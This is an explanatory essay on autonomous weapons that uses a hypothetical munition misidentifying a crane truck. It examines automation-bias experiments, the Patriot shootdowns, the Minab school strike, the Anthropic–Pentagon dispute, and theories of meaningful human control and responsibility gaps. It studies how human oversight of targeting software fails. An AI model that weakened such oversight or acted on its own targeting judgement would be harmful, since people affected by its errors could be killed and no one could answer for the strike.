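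Average civilian deaths per strike across the whole area are not enough to judge by, because an acceptable average can include a strike that would kill many people. Suppose 19 of the 20 launchers stand alone, where strikes would kill no civilians, and the other is beside a school, where a strike would kill 40 children. The average is two deaths per strike, which a commander might accept for a valuable target.

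The ICRC also rejects such averages because it requires every possible strike to be proportionate. It agrees with Sari that users cannot assess the specific harm and advantage of a particular strike. It again proposes limiting the mission until even the worst possible strike would be acceptable. This can work in open desert, but hardly in a city, where damage to a power line or water main can also harm people far from the explosion.

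The military advantage is sometimes easier to foresee. If several munitions attack radars in one operation to break an air-defence system, the ICRC allows the commander to judge each strike's value in light of the whole operation. Otherwise each strike needs its own justification, and destroying a launcher may achieve much less at the end of a 40-minute mission than at the start.

Choosing between targets raises the same problem. When several military objectives would bring a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. A munition that always attacks the vehicle with the highest score would not apply this rule.

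### Three ways to judge proportionality after activation

Sari sees three ways for planners to meet the duties that arise once the weapon has found a target.

They could automate the judgement. Software can already do parts of it, such as counting the people it detects within the blast radius. Comparing their lives with a military advantage is much harder, and nearly everyone agrees that current AI systems cannot do this adequately. One reason, which Jensen quotes from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, is that software learns from examples with precise labels, while the law's terms are vague by design. They leave room for context, and for commanders to defend their decisions afterwards. Developers can label 10,000 pictures as "launcher" or "not launcher", but experts would often disagree about whether a given number of deaths was "excessive".

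Planners could instead program the weapon to hold fire whenever civilians may be near. This avoids the hardest judgement and requires less capable technology. Suppose 5 of the 20 launchers have civilians nearby, and the munition is equally likely to find any of the 20. Without a check, there is a 25% chance that it will attack one of those five. If the software detects the civilians nine times in ten and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to about 3%.

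But the software would have to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Launchers have crews, so a munition that held fire whenever it detected people would fail to attack many of its intended targets. It might also fail to detect people inside a vehicle, like the two in the crane truck. Sari adds that civilian objects are harder to avoid than civilians, since few places in a populated country are far from a house, a road or a power line. A more cautious setting would also make the weapon less useful, and an enemy who learned of the setting could protect launchers by parking them in villages.

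The remaining option is for the munition to send its picture of the launcher and the surroundings to an operator, who would judge the expected harm and permit or stop the attack. The ICRC thinks the duty to choose means of attack that spare civilians may sometimes require a commander to prefer a weapon that allows this kind of intervention. This takes time and requires a data link, which an enemy can jam. If the operator must approve each target, the weapon is no longer operating autonomously, at least for that strike.

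## Does a human who approves or can stop the strike make the decision?

No operator had to approve the strike on the crane truck, which had a score of 0.96. Requiring a person's approval has become a common way to regulate automated decisions, in war and elsewhere. Whether that person makes the decision depends on what they know, how much time they have and what happens if they do nothing.

### Approval and veto

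Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, explains the usual terms. A human "in the loop" must authorise each use of force. A human "on the loop" supervises a system that can find and fire on targets by itself, and may have only a short time to veto an attack.

In practice, requiring approval differs from allowing a veto when the operator does not respond. If the operator is distracted or the data link fails, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, while a weapon subject only to a veto attacks.

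Approval can be a very small act. Palantir, an American data company, makes targeting software called the Maven Smart System. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that parts of the company's platform can be automated until a person only approves a target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet.

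Bode argues that adding a person at the end of such a process may create only the appearance of control, and that it draws attention away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data.

### What a real decision requires

An operator decides whether the munition will strike this particular truck only if something about the truck could have changed the operator's answer. For that, the operator needs information the software has not already used, such as a second camera angle or a report that builders are working nearby. The score alone is not enough, because the munition has already compared it with the threshold.

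The operator also needs time to use the information. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, although *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

Understanding the system matters because the score is easy to misread. An operator who takes a score of 0.96 to mean a 96% chance that the target is a launcher will approve a strike that has about a one-in-three chance of hitting one. The operator must also be free to refuse. If refusals need a written explanation but approvals don't, or if a superior has demanded a set number of strikes by nightfall, the operator may approve the strike even after seeing the crane.

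One objection is that a careless decision is still a decision. An operator who has a clear picture and plenty of time but approves without looking has chosen to take the risk. That seems right, and it is a reason to blame the operator. But the objection doesn't apply to an operator who had only the score, because looking harder would have revealed nothing more.

### Ten seconds and a score of 0.96

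Suppose the munition must now ask for approval. The operator's screen shows "launcher, 0.96" and the operator has ten seconds to answer.

About 38 vehicles in the search area pass the 0.94 threshold, and 18 of them are launchers. Mezzacappa and colleagues surveyed soldiers, who on average wanted an AI to report 70–80% confidence before they acted on it. An operator with a similar standard who trusted the scores would approve all 38 strikes, about half of them on vehicles that aren't launchers.

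An operator who knew how rare launchers were could do better by refusing to strike any vehicle that scored below 0.98, the score at which a vehicle has an even chance of being a launcher. But the commander could get the same result without an operator by raising the threshold to 0.98.

The operator can contribute more to the decision if the screen also shows a picture. Suppose the operator can tell launchers from other vehicles 84% of the time, the Pentagon's figure for human analysts, and that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. The table shows what would happen to the 38 matches.

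| Operator | Launchers attacked | Other vehicles attacked | Share of strikes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every match | 18 | about 20 | 48% |
| Follows their own judgement | about 15 | about 3 | 83% |
| Gives way to the software in 60% of disagreements | about 17 | about 13 | 56% |

An operator who judges independently prevents about 17 wrongful strikes but also causes three launchers to be missed, while one who usually defers to the system prevents only about seven wrongful strikes.

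Even the middle row is optimistic, because few people are likely to reach 84% in ten seconds and the operator sees the same picture as the software. If the raised arm of a crane causes the software to misclassify the truck as a launcher and the operator makes the same mistake, the operator's agreement adds little independent evidence.

A veto also makes delay dangerous. Suppose an operator with good independent judgement answers in time for only half the matches. If the munition needs approval, it attacks about eight launchers and two other vehicles. If it attacks unless the operator objects, it attacks about 17 launchers and 11 other vehicles. The operator is equally skilled in both cases, so the nine extra wrongful strikes come entirely from letting the munition attack when the operator doesn't answer.

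### Experiments on trust in machine advice

The 60% figure is close to what Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They told participants they were in a simulation of drone warfare in which mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

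A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, but they didn't know its advice was random.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
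| Reversed the choice to fire or hold fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

A humanlike appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid robot and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. When the robot agreed with them, participants who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident, even though its agreement was random and therefore no evidence that they were right.

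These results probably overstate how often an operator would defer to the system about the crane truck. Participants were working from memory, and the image in front of them held no clue to the right answer, whereas an operator can look for a crane. Holbrook and colleagues did not recruit military participants, and they say the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. On the other hand, participants could take as long as they liked, and Bode cites research suggesting that people rely more on automated systems under the kind of pressure common in war.

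Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults a task in which they could check the answer themselves. The participants came from nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. They had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own.

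The experiment measured automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Kahn and colleagues compare the result to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence. On this account, a little familiarity with AI can make people trust it too much, and greater knowledge brings their trust closer to an appropriate level.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier trials, careful participants could see that the AI was wrong. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the researchers estimated that cadets switched to the AI's answer on these trials 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the other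 group.

This is encouraging for armed forces that train their operators, but we can't tell from the experiment whether training caused the difference. The cadets took the test three years later than the comparison group, after AI tools had become much more common. They were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice compared with 52% for the other group, and the statistical adjustment may not remove all of that advantage.

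Neither experiment displayed a numerical confidence score, and the closest equivalent was a description of the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after advice from an adviser described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made little difference to the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-placed trust. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but the experiment randomised whether the advice was right, so the description did not predict accuracy. A high confidence score could mislead trained operators in the same way if the tests behind it were run in conditions unlike those in the search area.

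Reliable software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has approved strikes on 50 real launchers in a row may be less likely to notice that the next target is a crane.

The aircraft test also provides little evidence about vetoes. A supervisor with a veto would let a wrongful strike happen by failing to act when nothing prompts them. The test could not measure how often people do this, because participants always had to answer.

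People seem warier when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, several participants doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none reported following its advice blindly. But people may defer to a machine without noticing or admitting it. The crane truck case also called for a judgement about what the vehicle was, and people may trust a machine more on that than on ethics.

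### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Crews were supervising the batteries both times.

The first was the British Tornado jet that a battery destroyed on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and so as a threat to the battery. The jet did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the Patriot. According to the summary, if they had waited,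 the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

This crew chose to fire, but they had little independent information and believed that delay could kill them, so it is hard to see what would have led them to refuse.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 fighter, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after software misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes that an officer ordered the battery to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. By his account, people could have stopped the attack, but nobody gave a separate order to fire at this aircraft.

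The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, giving Patriot radars perhaps millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could lead to a shootdown. The crane truck case presents the same difficulty because launchers are rare. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training.

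### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

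The missiles that hit the school were Tomahawks, which fly to targets that people have assigned, so no autonomous weapon chose it. According to Just Security, the core finding of a preliminary military inquiry was a targeting error caused by outdated coding at the Defense Intelligence Agency. The case matters here because people approved the strike, using software that helped them work quickly.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that gives the most detailed account of the causes. American databases listed the site as military, but satellite pictures showed that walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. A 2018 picture showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

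Someone whose job was to look for civilians might have caught the mistake, but the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel and planners had prepared some targets long before, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. But Bloomberg reported that staff used Maven to do in minutes what had once taken hours. Some at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

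Senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", which suggests a problem other than excessive trust in software. The New Arab adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's own target-development platform. If these accounts are right, some staff relied on software to raise a warning that never came, while commanders ignored warnings from other software.

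How far AI contributed to the Iran school strike is still disputed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human analysts. They said the site probably came from a target list compiled over decades. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data-processing tools had caused the error. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

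Palantir's defence is plausible if Maven worked as designed but was given a false database entry. It does not address the criticism that commanders relied on Maven for a check it was not built to make. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed.

The Pentagon has not published its findings. Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months and would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased. Until they are released,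 accounts of how much old intelligence, haste and software each contributed rest largely on unnamed officials.

Several people took part in approving the Minab strike, but the reports describe reviewers with outdated information, little time and, in some cases, a mistaken idea of what their software did. The number of approvals is therefore weak evidence of human control. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that mistakes are inevitable because operators have very little time to review.

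### Can people and machines catch each other's mistakes?

Supporters of human-machine teams can reply that these are failures of design. People and software tend to make different mistakes, so a good team should catch errors that either would miss alone. Albergotti argues that software comparing old and new satellite pictures, or even an internet search, could have revealed the school in Minab.

Operators can also cause deaths by distrusting a machine. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

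The experiments described above tested how people respond to bad advice, so they can't show how much a team would gain from accurate software. Holbrook and colleagues gave people random advice, and Kahn and colleagues randomised whether the advice was right.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest designing systems that make people deliberate before they see a machine's recommendation, or that show it only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in Holbrook's study had given an answer before the robot spoke, and most changed it when the robot disagreed. Asking operators for a first opinion may therefore not be enough if they can revise it afterwards.

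A stricter design would show the operator the picture without the label or score, record the operator's answer, and let the munition attack only if both operator and software had identified a launcher. The operator could not defer to the software, because they would answer without seeing its output. 83% of strikes would then be correct instead of 48%, as in the middle row of the earlier table, provided the operator was 84% accurate and made different mistakes from the software.

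Such a system needs a data link and enough time, and it would miss about three more launchers. Someone also has to check whether it works. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody assesses the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. He added that armed forces rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

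The operator and the software must also draw on different evidence. At Minab, a second reviewer might have seen a playground in a recent satellite picture, but one who consulted the same database would have found the site listed as military.

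## Who decides to strike when the algorithm picks the target?

In the crane truck case, the commander approved a rule that allowed attacks on launchers in a set area for 40 minutes and treated any object scoring 0.94 or more as a launcher. Nobody specifically approved an attack on the truck. Whether the commander still decided to strike it depends on whether approving a rule counts as deciding to strike each object that meets the rule's criteria.

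### Two rules and one truck

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller quotes a simple firing rule from Tim McFarland, under which the weapon fires if a camera image matches its database with more than 95% probability. Whoever adopts such a rule decides what kind of thing to attack without knowing which particular things will match.

In a 2018 paper that Heller discusses, the ICRC contrasts an ordinary order to attack with the instructions given to an autonomous weapon. An ordinary order names a target (a "specific armoured vehicle"), a place (such as a street corner) and a time ("now"). On this argument, someone who gives an autonomous weapon only a general target profile and limits does not apply their intent to each attack.

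The crane truck case involves two rules. The commander meant "attack launchers", but the munition's software applied "attack whatever scores 0.94 or more". Of the 1,000 vehicles in the search area, the first rule covers 20 and the second about 38. Only 18 vehicles fall under both, and the truck falls under only the second. A commander who knew the error rates knowingly adopted the second rule and accepted that about 20 vehicles that were not launchers would qualify. A commander who thought 0.94 meant that 94% of strikes would be right intended something much closer to the first rule.

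### A grid square, a minefield and a sentry

Armies gave orders of this general kind long before they had classifiers. An artillery battery, for example, could shell the grid square where the truck is parked without its gunners having seen the truck. Heller cites "barrage fire", which fills an area instead of aiming at a given target, and fire against areas where the enemy's exact position is unknown. Soldiers who fire this way intend to attack a space and presume that anything they hit there is a lawful target. Heller concludes that the ICRC's argument would condemn tactics that armies have used for decades without ethical objection.

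The comparison shows that people can decide on a strike without picking out an object. But everything in the shelled square is in danger because the commander chose the square, and only luck determines what the shells hit. The munition, by contrast, passed over most of the vehicles in its area and dived on one that matched, and the commander's choice of area doesn't explain why it was that one.

A minefield is a closer comparison, because a mine selects its targets by weight. Heller's naval examples are more selective. The Mark 46 torpedo, dropped from a helicopter after a sonar contact, seeks any submarine within range. The CAPTOR, a Cold War deep-water mine, compared acoustic signatures and released a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came near. Still, someone laying an ordinary mine can say beforehand what will set it off, which neither the munition's commander nor anyone else could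 do for a classifier that learned its target profile from pictures.

Suppose a sentry has orders to shoot anyone who crosses a line. A boy runs across it after a ball. The order covers him, but the sentry can see that he is a child and hold fire. If the sentry shoots, two people have made decisions, the officer about the line and the sentry about the boy. If a gun on a tripwire replaces the sentry, the officer's decision is the only one left.

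That second decision gives someone a chance to notice that a rule doesn't fit the case in front of them. Heller is right that many older weapons never allowed for it, and how much its absence matters depends on what the munition replaces. A munition that spares most civilian vehicles is an improvement on a barrage, and Heller emphasizes this potential for precision. But if it replaces a Reaper crew watching the truck, it removes the only people who might have seen the crane.

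### Five answers

In Heller's view, people decided to kill when they determined what kinds of objects the weapon would attack. Even the most sophisticated weapon is "a mechanism for giving effect to its operator's intentions". In the crane truck case, the first of these people is the commander, who chose the target class, area and time, set or accepted the threshold, and could have chosen not to launch the munition. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher and critic of autonomous weapons, concedes that such a weapon might be a tool with which an officer tries to kill "an indeterminate other". *Meaningful human command* (2023) builds on a similar idea and examines whether commanders can keep responsibility through directives they write before deployment.

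This argument works better for the 18 launchers than for the truck. The commander intended to destroy a launcher, and the strike on the truck failed to do that. The commander had decided only to risk hitting vehicles like the truck.

The argument that the developer made the decision starts from the gap between the two rules. The commander said "launcher", but the developer's work determined which images would count as one. Bo points out that programmers set a system's basic parameters and workers label the pictures it learns from. Bode adds that design features reflect their makers' choices, which are often value-laden. If the developer's training pictures showed crane trucks only from the side, the high score for a crane truck seen from above was largely fixed before any war began. If the developer had also locked the threshold at 0.94, the commander chose little beyond where and when. But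 the developer was not planning an attack, and the same software might have flown over empty desert without harming anyone.

Others would say the machine decided. When the weapon was activated, it was still unsettled whether the truck would survive. The software settled it by comparing 0.96 with the 0.94 threshold, and no other step in the chain connected the rule to this vehicle. Heller quotes the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who include "to discriminate on its own between targets" in an autonomous weapon's purpose, but replies that these weapons don't decide anything because they only carry out rules that people programmed.

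Human choices have earlier causes too, so the munition's program does not by itself show that it made no decision. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if prior causes explain it. On modern versions of this view, responsibility depends on whether someone can control their actions rationally. The munition fails this test because the driver's presence in the cab, an excellent reason not to strike, could make no difference unless it happened to change the score.

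Bode argues that agency is distributed. The capacity to decide and act arises from the interaction of people and software, and can lie anywhere between mostly human and mostly machine. Bo similarly describes control points throughout a weapon's life. This fits the crane truck case well, which involved a commander, engineers, labellers and testers. But when control is distributed, everyone involved can blame someone else, a danger that Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, whom Bo quotes, also see in ordinary strikes. Bo wants the law to reflect how control is actually distributed, so that responsibility isn't lost among the participants.

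Finally, perhaps nobody decided. No one had any belief about the truck, so no one judged that it should be destroyed. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, held that a human being must "decide afresh" each time force is used. By that standard, no one made the required decision. This seems the most accurate description of how this particular truck came to be hit. It would be a poor excuse, though, because someone did decide to use a weapon that would strike without anyone looking.

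### Changing one input at a time

Changing one input at a time helps test these answers. The table is based on two assumptions, that the truck is outside the smaller area and that better training pictures would have lowered the truck's score to 0.40.

| Change | Result for the truck | Whose choice | What they could foresee | Their discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.97 | The munition passes over it. | Whoever set the threshold | Fewer wrongful strikes and more missed launchers | Wide, if the design lets them change it |
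| Area of 5 by 5 km | The munition never scans it. | The commander | Fewer civilian vehicles within reach | Wide |
| Training pictures of crane trucks from above | The munition passes over it. | The developer | Confusion between launchers and similar vehicles | Wide for the developer, slight for a labeller |
| Another operator activates the munition with the same settings | The munition destroys it. | Nobody's | No more than the first operator could | Only whether to activate it |

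Three different choices would each have saved the truck, which supports the view that the decision was distributed. A different operator would not have changed the outcome, whereas a different Reaper operator might have recognised the crane. Another copy of the munition would have acted the same way. The software determined the outcome but had no discretion to reach a different one.

A smaller area could spare this truck without making a wrongful strike less likely. Suppose the launchers and other vehicles are spread evenly. A quarter of the area then holds 5 launchers and 245 other vehicles. About 4.5 of the launchers and 4.9 of the other vehicles pass the threshold, so the share of correct matches is still 48%. If the munition attacks one match at random, the smaller area only shifts the risk from the truck driver to another driver. The commander would do much better by using intelligence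 to draw the area around a suspected launcher site. If that area held 10 launchers and 40 other vehicles, about 92% of the matches would be correct.

The person who sets the threshold has similar influence. Raising it to 0.97 spares the truck but not a bus that scores 0.98. People who choose rules can predict roughly how many mistakes will happen, and sometimes what kind, but not who will suffer them.

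Asking whose choice altered the outcome isn't enough to establish who decided to strike. If the driver had lowered the crane's arm before parking, the score might have dropped below 0.94, and that would have changed the outcome. Yet nobody would say that the driver decided on the strike, because the driver couldn't foresee it and had no say in it.

Together, these tests favour a split answer. The commander decided on the rule, within limits that the developer and perhaps a headquarters had set, but no person decided to strike the truck. That was settled when the software compared the score with the threshold. The last human decision before that was to activate the system.

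### Causing, controlling and answering

A worker who labelled training pictures may have helped cause the strike without controlling it in any useful sense, and may not have known the pictures were for a weapon. The commander had a good deal of control over the risk, but none over which vehicle the munition would find.

In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) distinguishes three senses of moral responsibility. People are accountable if it is fair to blame or punish them, and answerable if they are in a position to explain or justify what happened. An act is attributable to them if it reflects their values and commitments.

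The commander can answer for launching the munition in that area with that threshold, but can't explain why a crane truck scored 0.96. The developer might be able to explain that score after examining the training data, but can't justify the choice of area. The strike itself doesn't reflect anyone's values, although if the commander never asked about false positives, that omission reveals something about the commander's values.

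Institutions can also hold people responsible for things they did not control. Bo cites research on aviation accidents showing that as automated systems took over more of the flying, pilots remained responsible and the nearest human operators took the blame. An armed force could similarly name one officer as responsible for everything a munition does. That officer could then be blamed for mistakes without having any more power to prevent them.

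### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Developers usually influence strikes through design. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, also wanted a say in how the Pentagon could use it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had been using a version of Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

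In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He added that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. On 27 February 2026, the day after the statement, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced he would designate it a supply-chain risk.

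Anthropic's restriction applied to a class of uses. It would have kept Claude out of autonomous weapons without deciding whether any particular target was struck. In a Pentagon memorandum, however, Under Secretary Emil Michael accused the company of claiming "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said this referred to a meeting in December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. Such calls would have involved the company much more closely in individual operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

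The court also found that Anthropic could not have enforced its terms by technical means. Once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, the company can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic wanted a say but had no control over individual uses. The crane truck munition's developer is in nearly the opposite position, because nobody consulted it about the mission but its training data affected every score.

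Each side had a serious argument. Anthropic based its limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, which commanders may lack. The government answers to voters for how it fights, and a supplier's restrictions limit commanders' options, especially once their systems depend on its product. Courts have split over the government's response. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority cited the risk that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation.

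Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Rao and a colleague suggested that its unpredictability could help justify the government's distrust. Anthropic had a similar concern but concluded that Claude should not yet choose targets. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing. The case concerns the government's power to exclude a supplier, so it won't determine who decides when an autonomous weapon strikes.

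### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners want weapons to remain under "meaningful human control", but Heller notes that states disagree about what this requires. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, it is not enough for a person to be present, or to contribute causally without being able to understand what the system can do.

They propose two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use. Kozlovski explains that this person must be able to understand the system's capabilities and appreciate their moral responsibility for what it does. Neither condition requires an operator to approve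 each strike, so an autonomous weapon could in principle satisfy both.

The crane truck munition followed the commander's settings exactly, but those settings poorly represented the commander's reasons, which were to destroy launchers and spare civilians. Replacing a launcher with a crane truck reversed the moral case for attacking, but the munition behaved the same way. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this general pattern, in which a system tracks people's immediate reasons perfectly but fails to track their more distant ones.

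The tracing condition probably isn't met either, because no one person may have known both the classifier's errors and the area well enough to foresee the strike. Appointing a responsible officer afterwards would not fix this. Kozlovski similarly argues that, in the case of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018, just designating the safety driver as responsible would not satisfy the condition. The driver would also have needed suitable training and a system that made it practical to act on that responsibility.

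Kozlovski's main objection concerns cases where the relevant reasons don't favour a single action. Suppose the munition finds a real launcher with two farm workers nearby, and conscientious commanders would disagree about whether to attack. Either choice would fit the reasons, so the tracking condition can't explain why the munition made the one it did. The choice would depend on a setting that nobody chose with farm workers in mind.

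*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also describes the philosopher Veluwenkamp's worry that some moral reasons apply to everyone. If a munition holds fire near a school because killing children is wrong, its behaviour fits the commander's, the developer's and the enemy's reasons equally well. Tracking therefore can't identify who controls the weapon or who should answer for it. This is a strong objection to any theory that bases responsibility on tracking alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require tracing, but then tracing has to identify the responsible person, and in the crane truck case there may be no one who meets that condition.

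## Who can be prosecuted when no officer chose the target?

Two people died in the crane truck, but no person decided to attack it. Criminal courts convict people for what they themselves did, knew and intended, so a court might find that nobody committed a crime.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a wrongful harm for which nobody can fairly or legally be held responsible. According to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate, Andreas Matthias first used the term for autonomous machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in 2007.

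Matthias argued that people normally answer for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. They can't do this with a machine that keeps learning in use. The manufacturer can't foresee what it will learn and the operator can't tell what it has learned, so blaming either would be unjust.

Sparrow considered who might answer for a wrongful strike. The programmer may not be to blame if buyers were warned that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target. The commander's orders influence which target the weapon attacks but don't determine it. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons in war would be unethical "unless someone can be held responsible for the decisions they make".

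Sparrow had in mind machines far more independent than the crane truck munition. Heller notes that Sparrow thought the autonomous weapons of his day were still comparable to other long-range weapons. The munition's software did not change in flight, and testers could have measured how often it mistook other vehicles for launchers. The commander could have predicted that some strikes would hit the wrong vehicles, though not that this one would.

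One common reply to Sparrow is that anyone who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking that risk. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI does not fundamentally change the moral position. It says artillery, strategic bombing and guided missiles had already put distance between those who use force and those who suffer from it, and that AI speeds up this trend. The philosopher Vincent Müller, whom Heller quotes, accepts that there will be some responsibility gaps but doesn't think rare ones justify a ban. He calls a principle that allows no gaps "untenable in practice".

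The gamble is a good reason to blame the commander morally. To convict, a court needs a crime whose definition covers it.

### The war crime of attacking civilians

Only people can commit war crimes. The Geneva Graduate Institute reports that the governments negotiating on autonomous weapons appear to agree that legal responsibility will lie with a human.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are not taking part in the fighting. Additional Protocol I contains a similar crime, but the attack must be wilful and cause death or serious injury. As Bo points out in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, neither treaty makes it a crime merely to neglect precautions such as target verification. The commander may have broken the law by sending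 the munition over an area full of civilian vehicles, but that breach alone is not a war crime.

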